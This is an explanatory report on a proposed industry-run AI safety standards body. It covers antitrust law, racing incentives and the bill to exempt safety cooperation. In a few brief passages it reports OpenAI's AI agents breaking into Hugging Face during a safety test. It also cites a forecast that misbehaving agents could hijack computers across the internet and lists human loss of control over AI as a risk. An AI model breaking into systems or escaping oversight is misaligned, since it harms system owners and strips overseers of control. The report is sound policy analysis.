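# A joint AI safety body run by competing developers: shared data, antitrust law and the record of self-regulation

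## The proposed standards body and the ideas needed to judge it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up and run a safety organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to press reports of September 2026. All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they compete with one another. SAFA would therefore be a joint safety body, meaning an organisation that competing frontier developers set up and fund to write safety standards, pool data or check compliance.

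The plan became public on 24 September 2026, when the technology news outlet The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have launched it or published a charter, and the fullest accounts of the plan date from late September.

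The companies have announced much less than reporters have learned. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that the joint work concerned a standards body and said the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The body's reported name, launch date, leadership candidates and tasks all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the main points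 for the technology site The Next Web but said the site had not independently verified them.

### What SAFA would do, and what its founders had not decided

The most detailed account of the reporting, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes a working group that was already discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and science adviser. The names included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the venture capitalist David Friedberg. For science adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded and leads METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's AI testing centre.

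The group had not yet approached some of these people, and it was unclear whether all of them were still under consideration. The list is better evidence of the kind of body the companies want, one respected in both political parties and among safety researchers, than of who will lead it. Christiano's inclusion also points to a difficulty in staffing any such body, since few people who know the field well are free of ties like his. He is connected to one of the companies that SAFA would judge and to the government office whose work it might duplicate.

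SAFA's intended work falls into four parts:

- It would support testing by outside parties before a developer releases a model.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The example on everyone's mind was a recent one: during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code.
- It would spell out how the companies should carry out safety promises they had already made voluntarily. A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities means little until somebody settles which tests count and what result should delay a release.
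- It would certify independent auditors, both firms and individuals.

Under this plan, SAFA would mostly write rules and license inspectors. Some members of the working group also wanted it to run its own safety and capability tests, but this was still in dispute. The choice affects its budget, the staff it must hire and how much access it needs to each company's systems.

The choice also affects its relations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), the office in the US Commerce Department that already tests frontier models for the government. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an online reference, lists evaluation agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which apply to models before and after release. The tests cover cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and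 a few other abilities with civilian and military uses. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot legally require a developer to submit a model.

李 reported that some members of SAFA's working group thought CAISI had too few resources for the growing amount of testing that frontier models need, and proposed building further tests on top of CAISI's. Nobody had settled who would do what, or whether the two would duplicate work. A division of labour could help both, since CAISI has security expertise and SAFA would have money. But if a private tester had more staff and better access, its judgments could come to carry more weight than CAISI's, and the government would then depend on the industry for its knowledge of the industry's products.

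Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation, so three companies would have a large say in which of their competitors must submit to it. Some people in the industry told reporters they feared a new barrier to entry, above all for open-model developers with no part in writing the standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The FMF is an older industry non-profit for AI safety that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded.

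The largest gap in the plan is enforcement. Stan noted that, as of 28 September, the plan's backers had not said what powers SAFA would have. A private body can usually impose only penalties its members agreed to in advance, such as publishing a failure, charging a fine, withdrawing a certificate or expelling a member. Expulsion hurts a company only if customers, insurers or governments care about membership, and a company free to leave can escape the other penalties by doing so. Until the founders publish membership terms, it is impossible to tell whether SAFA could stop a release that a founder badly wanted to make.

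### Why the companies went ahead without the government

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because testing at this scale needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

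The administration was moving in a similar direction. At the start of July it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, building on an executive order that President Trump had issued in June, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Later in the summer officials circulated a second, more ambitious draft order. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen a draft and spoke to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body with power to make and enforce rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. By 28 August progress on the draft had stalled, according to *US still pinning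 down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

Accounts of why the draft order collapsed differ in emphasis. 李 attributes it to open opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both of whom had questioned new AI regulation. Stan attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. Both can be true, since prominent executives can weaken that support by lobbying the president, and Zuckerberg had reportedly telephoned Trump about the proposed regulator. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the call and notes that industry, not government, would have run both of the models then under consideration. When the draft order collapsed, the companies lost a government mandate and perhaps a supervisor, but government would not have written the rules under either model.

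The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to the same anonymous reporting. If that is right, SAFA is partly a response to an official request. The timing fits, since Lehane's "several weeks" would put the start of the companies' cooperation around August, near the time the order stalled. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies had been talking about such a body even before 12 September. On that day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, which gave the existing talks a public occasion. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all backed him.

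Senior officials in Washington, meanwhile, had met almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Yet on 14 September Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax". Congress was about to leave for the November elections, and Bloomberg described the chance of any AI bill passing before the end of the year as slim.

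On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch with technology executives. It asks AI developers for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timeline. Zuckerberg had drafted it, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and would not be the only thing the industry ever did. The accord appears to change little for SAFA, since it creates no body to write standards or check compliance. But it gives companies that dislike SAFA another, much less demanding pledge to point to.

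### Self-regulation and antitrust law in brief

Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules. In its loosest form, a trade association publishes a code and trusts its members to follow it. In its strictest form, a self-regulatory organisation fines and expels members, while a government agency approves its rules and can overrule it. The companies originally took the strict form as their model, but planned something closer to the loose form after the order stalled.

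Any body that brings competitors together to make rules is also subject to antitrust law, which protects competition. The central provision in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids firms from making agreements that restrain trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

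Section 1 applies only to agreements. It doesn't cover a decision by Anthropic alone to hold a model back for three months, but it does cover a promise between Anthropic and OpenAI that both will wait. The agreement need not be in writing, because a court can infer one from conduct. When competitors control an association and adopt its rules together, courts can treat those rules as agreements among the competitors, so SAFA's standards could be challenged under Section 1.

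Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their justification. Price fixing is the standard example, and others include rigging bids and dividing up customers. Courts have found that such agreements almost always harm competition, so they do not examine the market in each case. The Justice Department can prosecute the people involved as criminals. Courts often treat output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would, the same way.

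Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff usually has to show a substantial harm first, such as higher prices, lower quality or less innovation, often by showing that the firms together have power over the market. The defendants then offer a benefit to competition, for example that a common standard lets buyers compare products. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit with a less harmful agreement. If that fails too, the court balances the remaining harms and benefits. It counts only benefits to competition and does not ask whether the public would be better off overall with less competition. This makes it harder to defend an agreement whose whole purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

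The outcome of a case therefore depends heavily on which rule applies. Defendants can justify their agreement under the rule of reason and frequently win, though the case may take years and cost a great deal. If the per se rule applies, they have almost no defense left once the plaintiff proves the agreement.

Private parties can also sue under federal antitrust law. Any person whose business or property suffers from a violation can sue for three times the damage, plus the cost of a lawyer. If customers prove that an unlawful agreement cost them $100 million, they collect $300 million, and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum. A business customer that paid more for AI services could bring such a suit, and so could a small developer that a joint standard had shut out of the market. Even if the White House asks three companies to agree on standards and the Justice Department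 decides not to object, private plaintiffs can still sue. Only Congress can remove that risk altogether, by passing an antitrust exemption, which is a law that shields defined conduct from antitrust liability. The companies and the press often call this a waiver.

### Three views of the plan

Supporters of a body run by the companies argue first that the developers have the engineers, computers and models to do the work, and can begin before Congress does. Lehane compared the effort to airlines, which have long helped one another on safety, and said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Supporters of such a body can also support legislation. Lehane said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, "Whatever we can get through".

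Others want the companies to cooperate but think they need legal protection to do so. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. Someone familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. An exemption would suit a company-run body and a government one equally well.

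The opposing camp wants government to set the rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules. But it argues that companies which might gain from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them", and that standards must be mandatory and enforceable. On this view, an antitrust exemption would seem a step backwards, because it would loosen one of the few laws that already constrain the companies as a group. Some competitors are also suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would be writing them. Both Gomez and the three companies he was attacking have a commercial interest in who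 writes the rules.

These camps disagree about values and also about facts concerning data, law and the record of self-regulation. Safety data is information that bears on whether a model is dangerous, including test results, incident reports, vulnerabilities, misuse patterns and details of safeguards. A joint body can judge little without it, but companies have reasons to withhold it. A rival can learn how far a model has come from a test result that reveals a dangerous ability, and a plaintiff may obtain an honest incident report. If companies will not share this data with a body they control, the case for that body is weak, and the case for a regulator with power to demand the data is stronger.

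Lehane's confidence about the law conflicts with the Banks-Schiff bill on how much protection the companies need. Part of the disagreement may come from grouping together agreements that a court would treat very differently, such as an agreement to tell competitors about newly discovered vulnerabilities and a coordinated slowdown, in which frontier developers agree to delay or pause training or releasing models. Both were under public discussion at the same time after Amodei's essay.

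Every camp relies on the record of self-regulation. Lehane cites airlines, while ARI points to AI developers that went back on their own safety commitments over the past year. Other industries have policed themselves for decades, some backed by a regulator and some not. Their accident rates, inspections and scandals are a better test of the SAFA plan than its founders' intentions.

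## The case for a safety body run by the companies

The heads of the frontier developers argue that a joint safety body run by the companies could do useful work now, and that government could supervise or replace it later. They do not claim that companies should make the final decisions on AI safety.

### The companies' stated reasons

Expertise is central to the original proposal, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would write its first tests in consultation with the developers and update them perhaps every quarter, since new models soon outgrow old tests. Later it would write its own tests and keep them private, so that no developer could tune a model to pass them. Developers would hand over models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, the law would require a model to pass them before release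 in the United States.

The companies also expect to move faster than Congress. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The bills now in Washington lend this some support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals on frontier AI, and most measures in the strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could be able to hijack computers across the entire internet. On that forecast, most of the act's measures would come too late even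 if it passed today.

But the executive branch could also act. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. SAFA may not have certified any auditors by then.

The companies' third reason is that they share the damage from accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Similar but milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. Developers with similar systems are likely to have similar failures, so a warning from one can help another avoid them. Politicians tend to hold the industry responsible as a group. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's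 website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws cited recent misbehaviour by AI agents and called on the frontier developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

None of the three companies has argued that such a body is enough. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block model releases from the day it opens. Hassabis's plan also included federal oversight. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* leaves the final decision on rules and safeguards to democratic governments. Stan reports that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and that he called for national and international standards. A SAFA without government oversight would therefore be less than any of them has asked for, and they could defend it only as a start.

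### Why a careful company fears being the only one

AI companies may need a joint body to make them careful even if accidents hurt them all. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard explanation. Safety work takes time and money, and customers may not pay more for a safer AI system because they cannot easily judge how safe it is. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product. If being first is valuable, a company that takes more care risks losing business to one that takes less. The companies then face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

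Suppose two companies each decide whether to be careful or to race. The numbers below are the first company's payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| First company races | 3 | 2 |

Here the first company prefers caution if its rival is cautious, because 4 is more than 3. If the rival races, it prefers to race too, because 2 is more than 0. Its choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the rival being cautious. Caution is better on average when 4*p* is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above two thirds. A company that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that both be cautious.

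If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 6, a company does 2 units better by racing, whatever its rival does, and no amount of trust changes its choice. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint body could succeed in the first game just by giving each company good reason to expect caution from the others, but in this one it has to change the payoffs, usually with a penalty.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team chooses how much care to take. More care slows a team down, but the more care the winner takes, the lower the chance of disaster. A leader takes more risks when a competitor is close behind, and hostility between teams makes losing worse. The danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which is awkward for anyone who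 wants companies to share data. However, each team in the model chooses only once, so it can't use what it learns to catch a cheat and respond.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that fear of losing drives risky choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Appetite for risk did not fully explain the participants' choices, which also depended on their opponents' behaviour, their own early choices and fear of falling behind. Playing a game for small stakes is very different from making decisions on a company board, but the pattern fits the first example above better than the second, since many players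 responded to what their opponents did.

Real companies have made similar conditional offers. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that when Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, Altman said that OpenAI would match the promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a developer's own interests at all, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, the companies' situation is closer to the game that trust can solve. Public offers are easy to make, though, and a company that intended to race would have reason to make them too.

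### Penalties depend on detection, and detection depends on data

Suppose the companies are in the harder game, and breaking the body's rules gains a company 2 units. A penalty deters violations only if its size multiplied by the probability of being caught is greater than 2. The penalty must be above 8 if the body catches a quarter of violations, but only above 2.5 if it catches 80%. A body that can't impose heavy penalties can partly compensate by catching more violations.

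The body needs data from its members to detect violations. Anyone can test a released model, but an outsider can't see a model that a company uses only internally, a training run in progress or an incident that staff kept quiet. A member that intends to break the rules can withhold data to lower its chance of being caught. If the penalty for cheating is 5 and the detection rate is 80%, the expected penalty is 4, which is enough to deter in this example. If the member can hide enough to bring the rate down to 25%, the expected penalty falls to 1.25 and the member gains by cheating. The body would therefore have to treat withholding data as a violation and punish it, or put its own people inside the companies.

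Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators takes the second route. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators also need a clear definition of a violation. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents, which would make it harder for two companies to disagree in good faith about whether one had broken a promise.

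*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why timing matters, using a model of two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and when the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to keep racing. In the model, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development speed, *α* is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

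- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and a lasting slowdown cannot hold.
- If it lies between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and slowing down are stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down is stable but racing is not.

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in the middle range. Both companies would be better off if they both slowed down. But if the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep a profit-seeking leader from slowing down first. In this range a joint body could help even without a penalty, because the threat of a renewed race would discourage cheating.

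The threat works only if companies find out about cheating soon enough. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay before deployment gives a cheating company more time to build a lead. For part of the middle range of danger, a slowdown survives only if that delay stays below a certain limit. The model has only two companies, and both know how large the danger is. Real developers disagree about that, and a developer whose leaders think the danger is small will behave as if the danger were in the lowest range.

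### Could a voluntary body punish anyone?

Critics can reply that a detection rate of 80% won't deter cheating if the penalty is close to zero. Because members can resign, the body can't impose a penalty larger than the value of membership. If membership is worth 3 units to a company and cheating gains it 2, the body must catch more than two thirds of violations to deter it. If cheating gains it 10, perhaps because a few months' lead would win a large share of the market, even certain detection won't deter it.

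Supporters can answer that companies may gain a great deal from membership, partly through publicity. Amodei says that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers.

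Customers could add to the pressure by asking developers for a certificate. A hospital or bank can't inspect a model's training, but it can refuse to buy from a developer without one. An insurer could charge an expelled member more or decline to cover it. Expulsion would then cost a developer money, provided that buyers and insurers trusted SAFA's judgment.

They would also work best for the less serious dangers. Askell and colleagues point out that some harms could be too large for a company or its insurer to pay for, so neither has a financial reason to take the full cost into account. Customers can't refuse a model that a company uses only for its own research. Cooperation is also easier when companies deal with one another repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation. That restraint disappears if progress becomes so fast that one large lead settles the contest. Hassabis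 proposes making the tests compulsory once they work, which would solve much of the problem but would require government involvement.

### Developers outside the body

The other main objection concerns companies that never join. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, some of whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model, but there are more than three. 李 reported that SAFA's first evaluations were expected not to cover Meta and many open-model developers. Hassabis's framework could cover any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country, but a voluntary American body cannot make a Chinese developer take part.

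How much it matters if a developer stays out depends on what the body does. If members share a newly discovered weakness and fix it, their own users are safer even if Meta doesn't join. Better tests and incident reports help in the same way. Members would lose some business to outsiders if testing delayed their releases, but a 30-day review is a small handicap for a company that is six months ahead.

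Outsiders are a much greater obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Suppose the best outsider is six months behind the members and keeps developing at full speed. If the members stop completely, it catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, it catches up in a year, by which time the members have made only six months' progress. In both cases the world's most advanced model arrives six months later than it would have, and the members have lost their lead. The members can choose when to slow down, but they can't make the total delay longer than the outsider's lag.

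Outsiders' lag might grow if they rely on copying the leaders, since slower leaders would give them less to copy. But it might shrink if researchers or customers moved to the companies that were still racing. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to improve safety methods, which is more than a six-month lead could provide. He therefore proposes that governments support coordination among companies in democratic countries and then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In his November essay, he calls for both talks with China and continued export controls.

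## The case for protecting safety cooperation from antitrust law

The government support that Amodei wants for coordination among AI companies may have to include protection from antitrust law. Several legal writers argue that the law discourages useful safety cooperation even where a court would probably allow it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks companies could test one another's models, share incident reports and build models together for safety testing without raising serious antitrust concerns. If somebody sued, courts might well uphold most of these projects under the rule of reason, but he worries that the companies' own lawyers will block them first.

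### How a company lawyer weighs the risk

Suppose a safety researcher wants to call a counterpart at a rival developer about a weakness that probably affects both companies' models, and asks the legal department first. The lawyer there has to consider the risk of a lawsuit, even one the company would win. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) lists what an AI company's chief lawyer would have in mind: years of litigation, triple damages, class actions that follow the first suit, and state attorneys general. Felstead was writing about a pause in AI development, but the same parties can sue over any agreement between rivals. State attorneys general can bring a federal antitrust case on behalf of their residents or use their own state's law, and no assurance from the Justice Department binds them.

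A lawyer could sensibly refuse a project that is very probably legal. Suppose the project is worth $2 million to the company. The lawyer estimates a 5% chance of a lawsuit, which would cost $30 million to defend, and a 5% chance of losing if sued, which would cost another $300 million in triple damages. The expected cost of a lawsuit is then $30 million plus 5% of $300 million, or $45 million. With a 5% chance of being sued, the company faces an expected legal cost of $2.25 million, which is more than the project is worth.

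Yet the company had a 99.75% chance of paying no damages. Two thirds of the expected cost comes from its legal defence, which the company must pay for even if it wins. If the project would have prevented $50 million of harm to other people, the calculation leaves that out.

Tim Schnabel, who heads the Law Reform Institute, and his co-author Crane argue in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, that having to ask for permission can itself deter or delay cooperation. Antitrust analysis depends on the details of each case and takes up a lot of lawyers' time, so busy researchers may not bother to ask, and a startup may have nobody to ask. A company can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge an arrangement, but the answer often takes months, and researchers who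 have found a security hole may need to act within days.

Competitors that want to cooperate also have less official reassurance than they used to. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, and had not replaced them when Schnabel and Crane wrote.

### Who is asking for what

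People who want an antitrust exemption for AI companies often want different things. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver to coordinate on the pace of development, and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree about the law less than it seems, because Lehane was discussing safety cooperation in general, not pace, when he said OpenAI needed no waiver.

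AI companies then reportedly asked for more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from an established company, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position.

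Felstead, Schnabel and Crane all want narrower protection. Felstead opposes "a general dispensation from antitrust law" and thinks any protection needs conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Schnabel and Crane support the bill that Senators Banks and Schiff have proposed, which allows a narrow set of purposes but covers a good deal of conduct, including coordinated slowdowns.

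### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in the House the same day. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists Google among the bill's supporters, along with several AI safety groups and trade associations, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The list also includes the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the bill, so Schnabel and Crane are defending a proposal they helped to shape, as they disclose.

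The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), to give the bill its full name, would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance, which includes software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. In both cases they would have to be addressing at least one of six risks:

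- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
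- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Outsiders gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating one of these risks or acting for one of the four countries.

Companies planning a joint delay would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long the delay could last. The notice would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public might never learn that rivals had agreed to slow down. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the companies by showing that their actions would probably increase the listed risks overall.

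The bill's protection for sharing information and assistance does not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, presents most of these as things that stay illegal under the bill, but the bill does not apply the exclusions to joint delays. If one company agreed to hold back its strongest model for biology while another held back its strongest model for hacking, that might look like dividing a market, but the bill could still protect the agreement if the companies proved that their purpose was to reduce a listed risk.

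The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must show in court that it probably acted in good faith and only for the allowed purpose. Courts seldom settle questions of motive without examining documents and hearing witnesses, so the company might still face a long case. In the example above, if the bill cut the chance of losing from 5% to 1%, the expected legal cost would fall from $2.25 million to $1.65 million. The lawyer would now approve the project, but only just, because $1.5 million of that is still the cost of defending the case. The bill would reduce the expected cost much more if it discouraged plaintiffs from suing at all.

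The purpose requirement could also cause trouble, because no more than an "insubstantial part" of the companies' action may serve any other purpose. Stopping a Chinese company from copying a model protects national security, but it also protects the developer's sales, and a plaintiff would point that out. Courts would have to decide whether a commercial benefit counts as a purpose.

Earlier versions gave companies less protection. The Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft, which Felstead quotes, covered only information and assistance. Latta's June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), added exchanges of information meant to coordinate a delay. It required notice to the FTC as well, and the protection would have lapsed if either the FTC or the attorney general determined that companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably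 anticompetitive. The July bill protects the actual agreement to delay, removes the FTC's role and requires the attorney general to convince a court before the protection ends.

Congress does not appear to have moved the bill far. The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and in late August FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), still listed that as the last action. The defence bill, which Congress passes every year, offers a quicker route. In mid-September Bloomberg's source described the exemption as part of that bill. But *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that week that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. That wording makes it doubtful that the exemption was still in the bill.

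### Other ways to protect cooperation

Felstead also suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under that law, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to organisations that develop standards. Those that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. In the example, this limit alone would reduce the expected legal cost to $1.75 million. Defendants who win may also recover their lawyers' fees, which discourages weak lawsuits and reduces the largest part of the cost.

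The act would not help the researcher who wants to make a phone call, because it only protects people making or carrying out a contract. It also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability in a model. Companies would have to agree on each pause through a transparent process, with a time limit and a way to review the decision, whereas a pause under the Banks-Schiff bill could be secret and open-ended.

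The Justice Department and the FTC could act faster than Congress by issuing new guidelines, and in 2026 they asked for public comment on what these should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, or conditions under which companies could cooperate without fear of legal action. The old guidelines had safe harbours, but these would probably not have helped the largest AI developers. One applied when the companies together had no more than 20% of the market, and another when at least three independent research efforts could compete with a joint research project. New guidelines could drop such limits, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the next administration could withdraw them.

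Congress could also solve the antitrust problem without exempting anyone, by requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a defined level of danger. Felstead points out that any company that stopped would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Has antitrust law stopped a specific project?

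The best evidence that antitrust law has held back safety cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). He told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and some Chinese companies have used it to copy American models without permission. Meserole said antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it at all.

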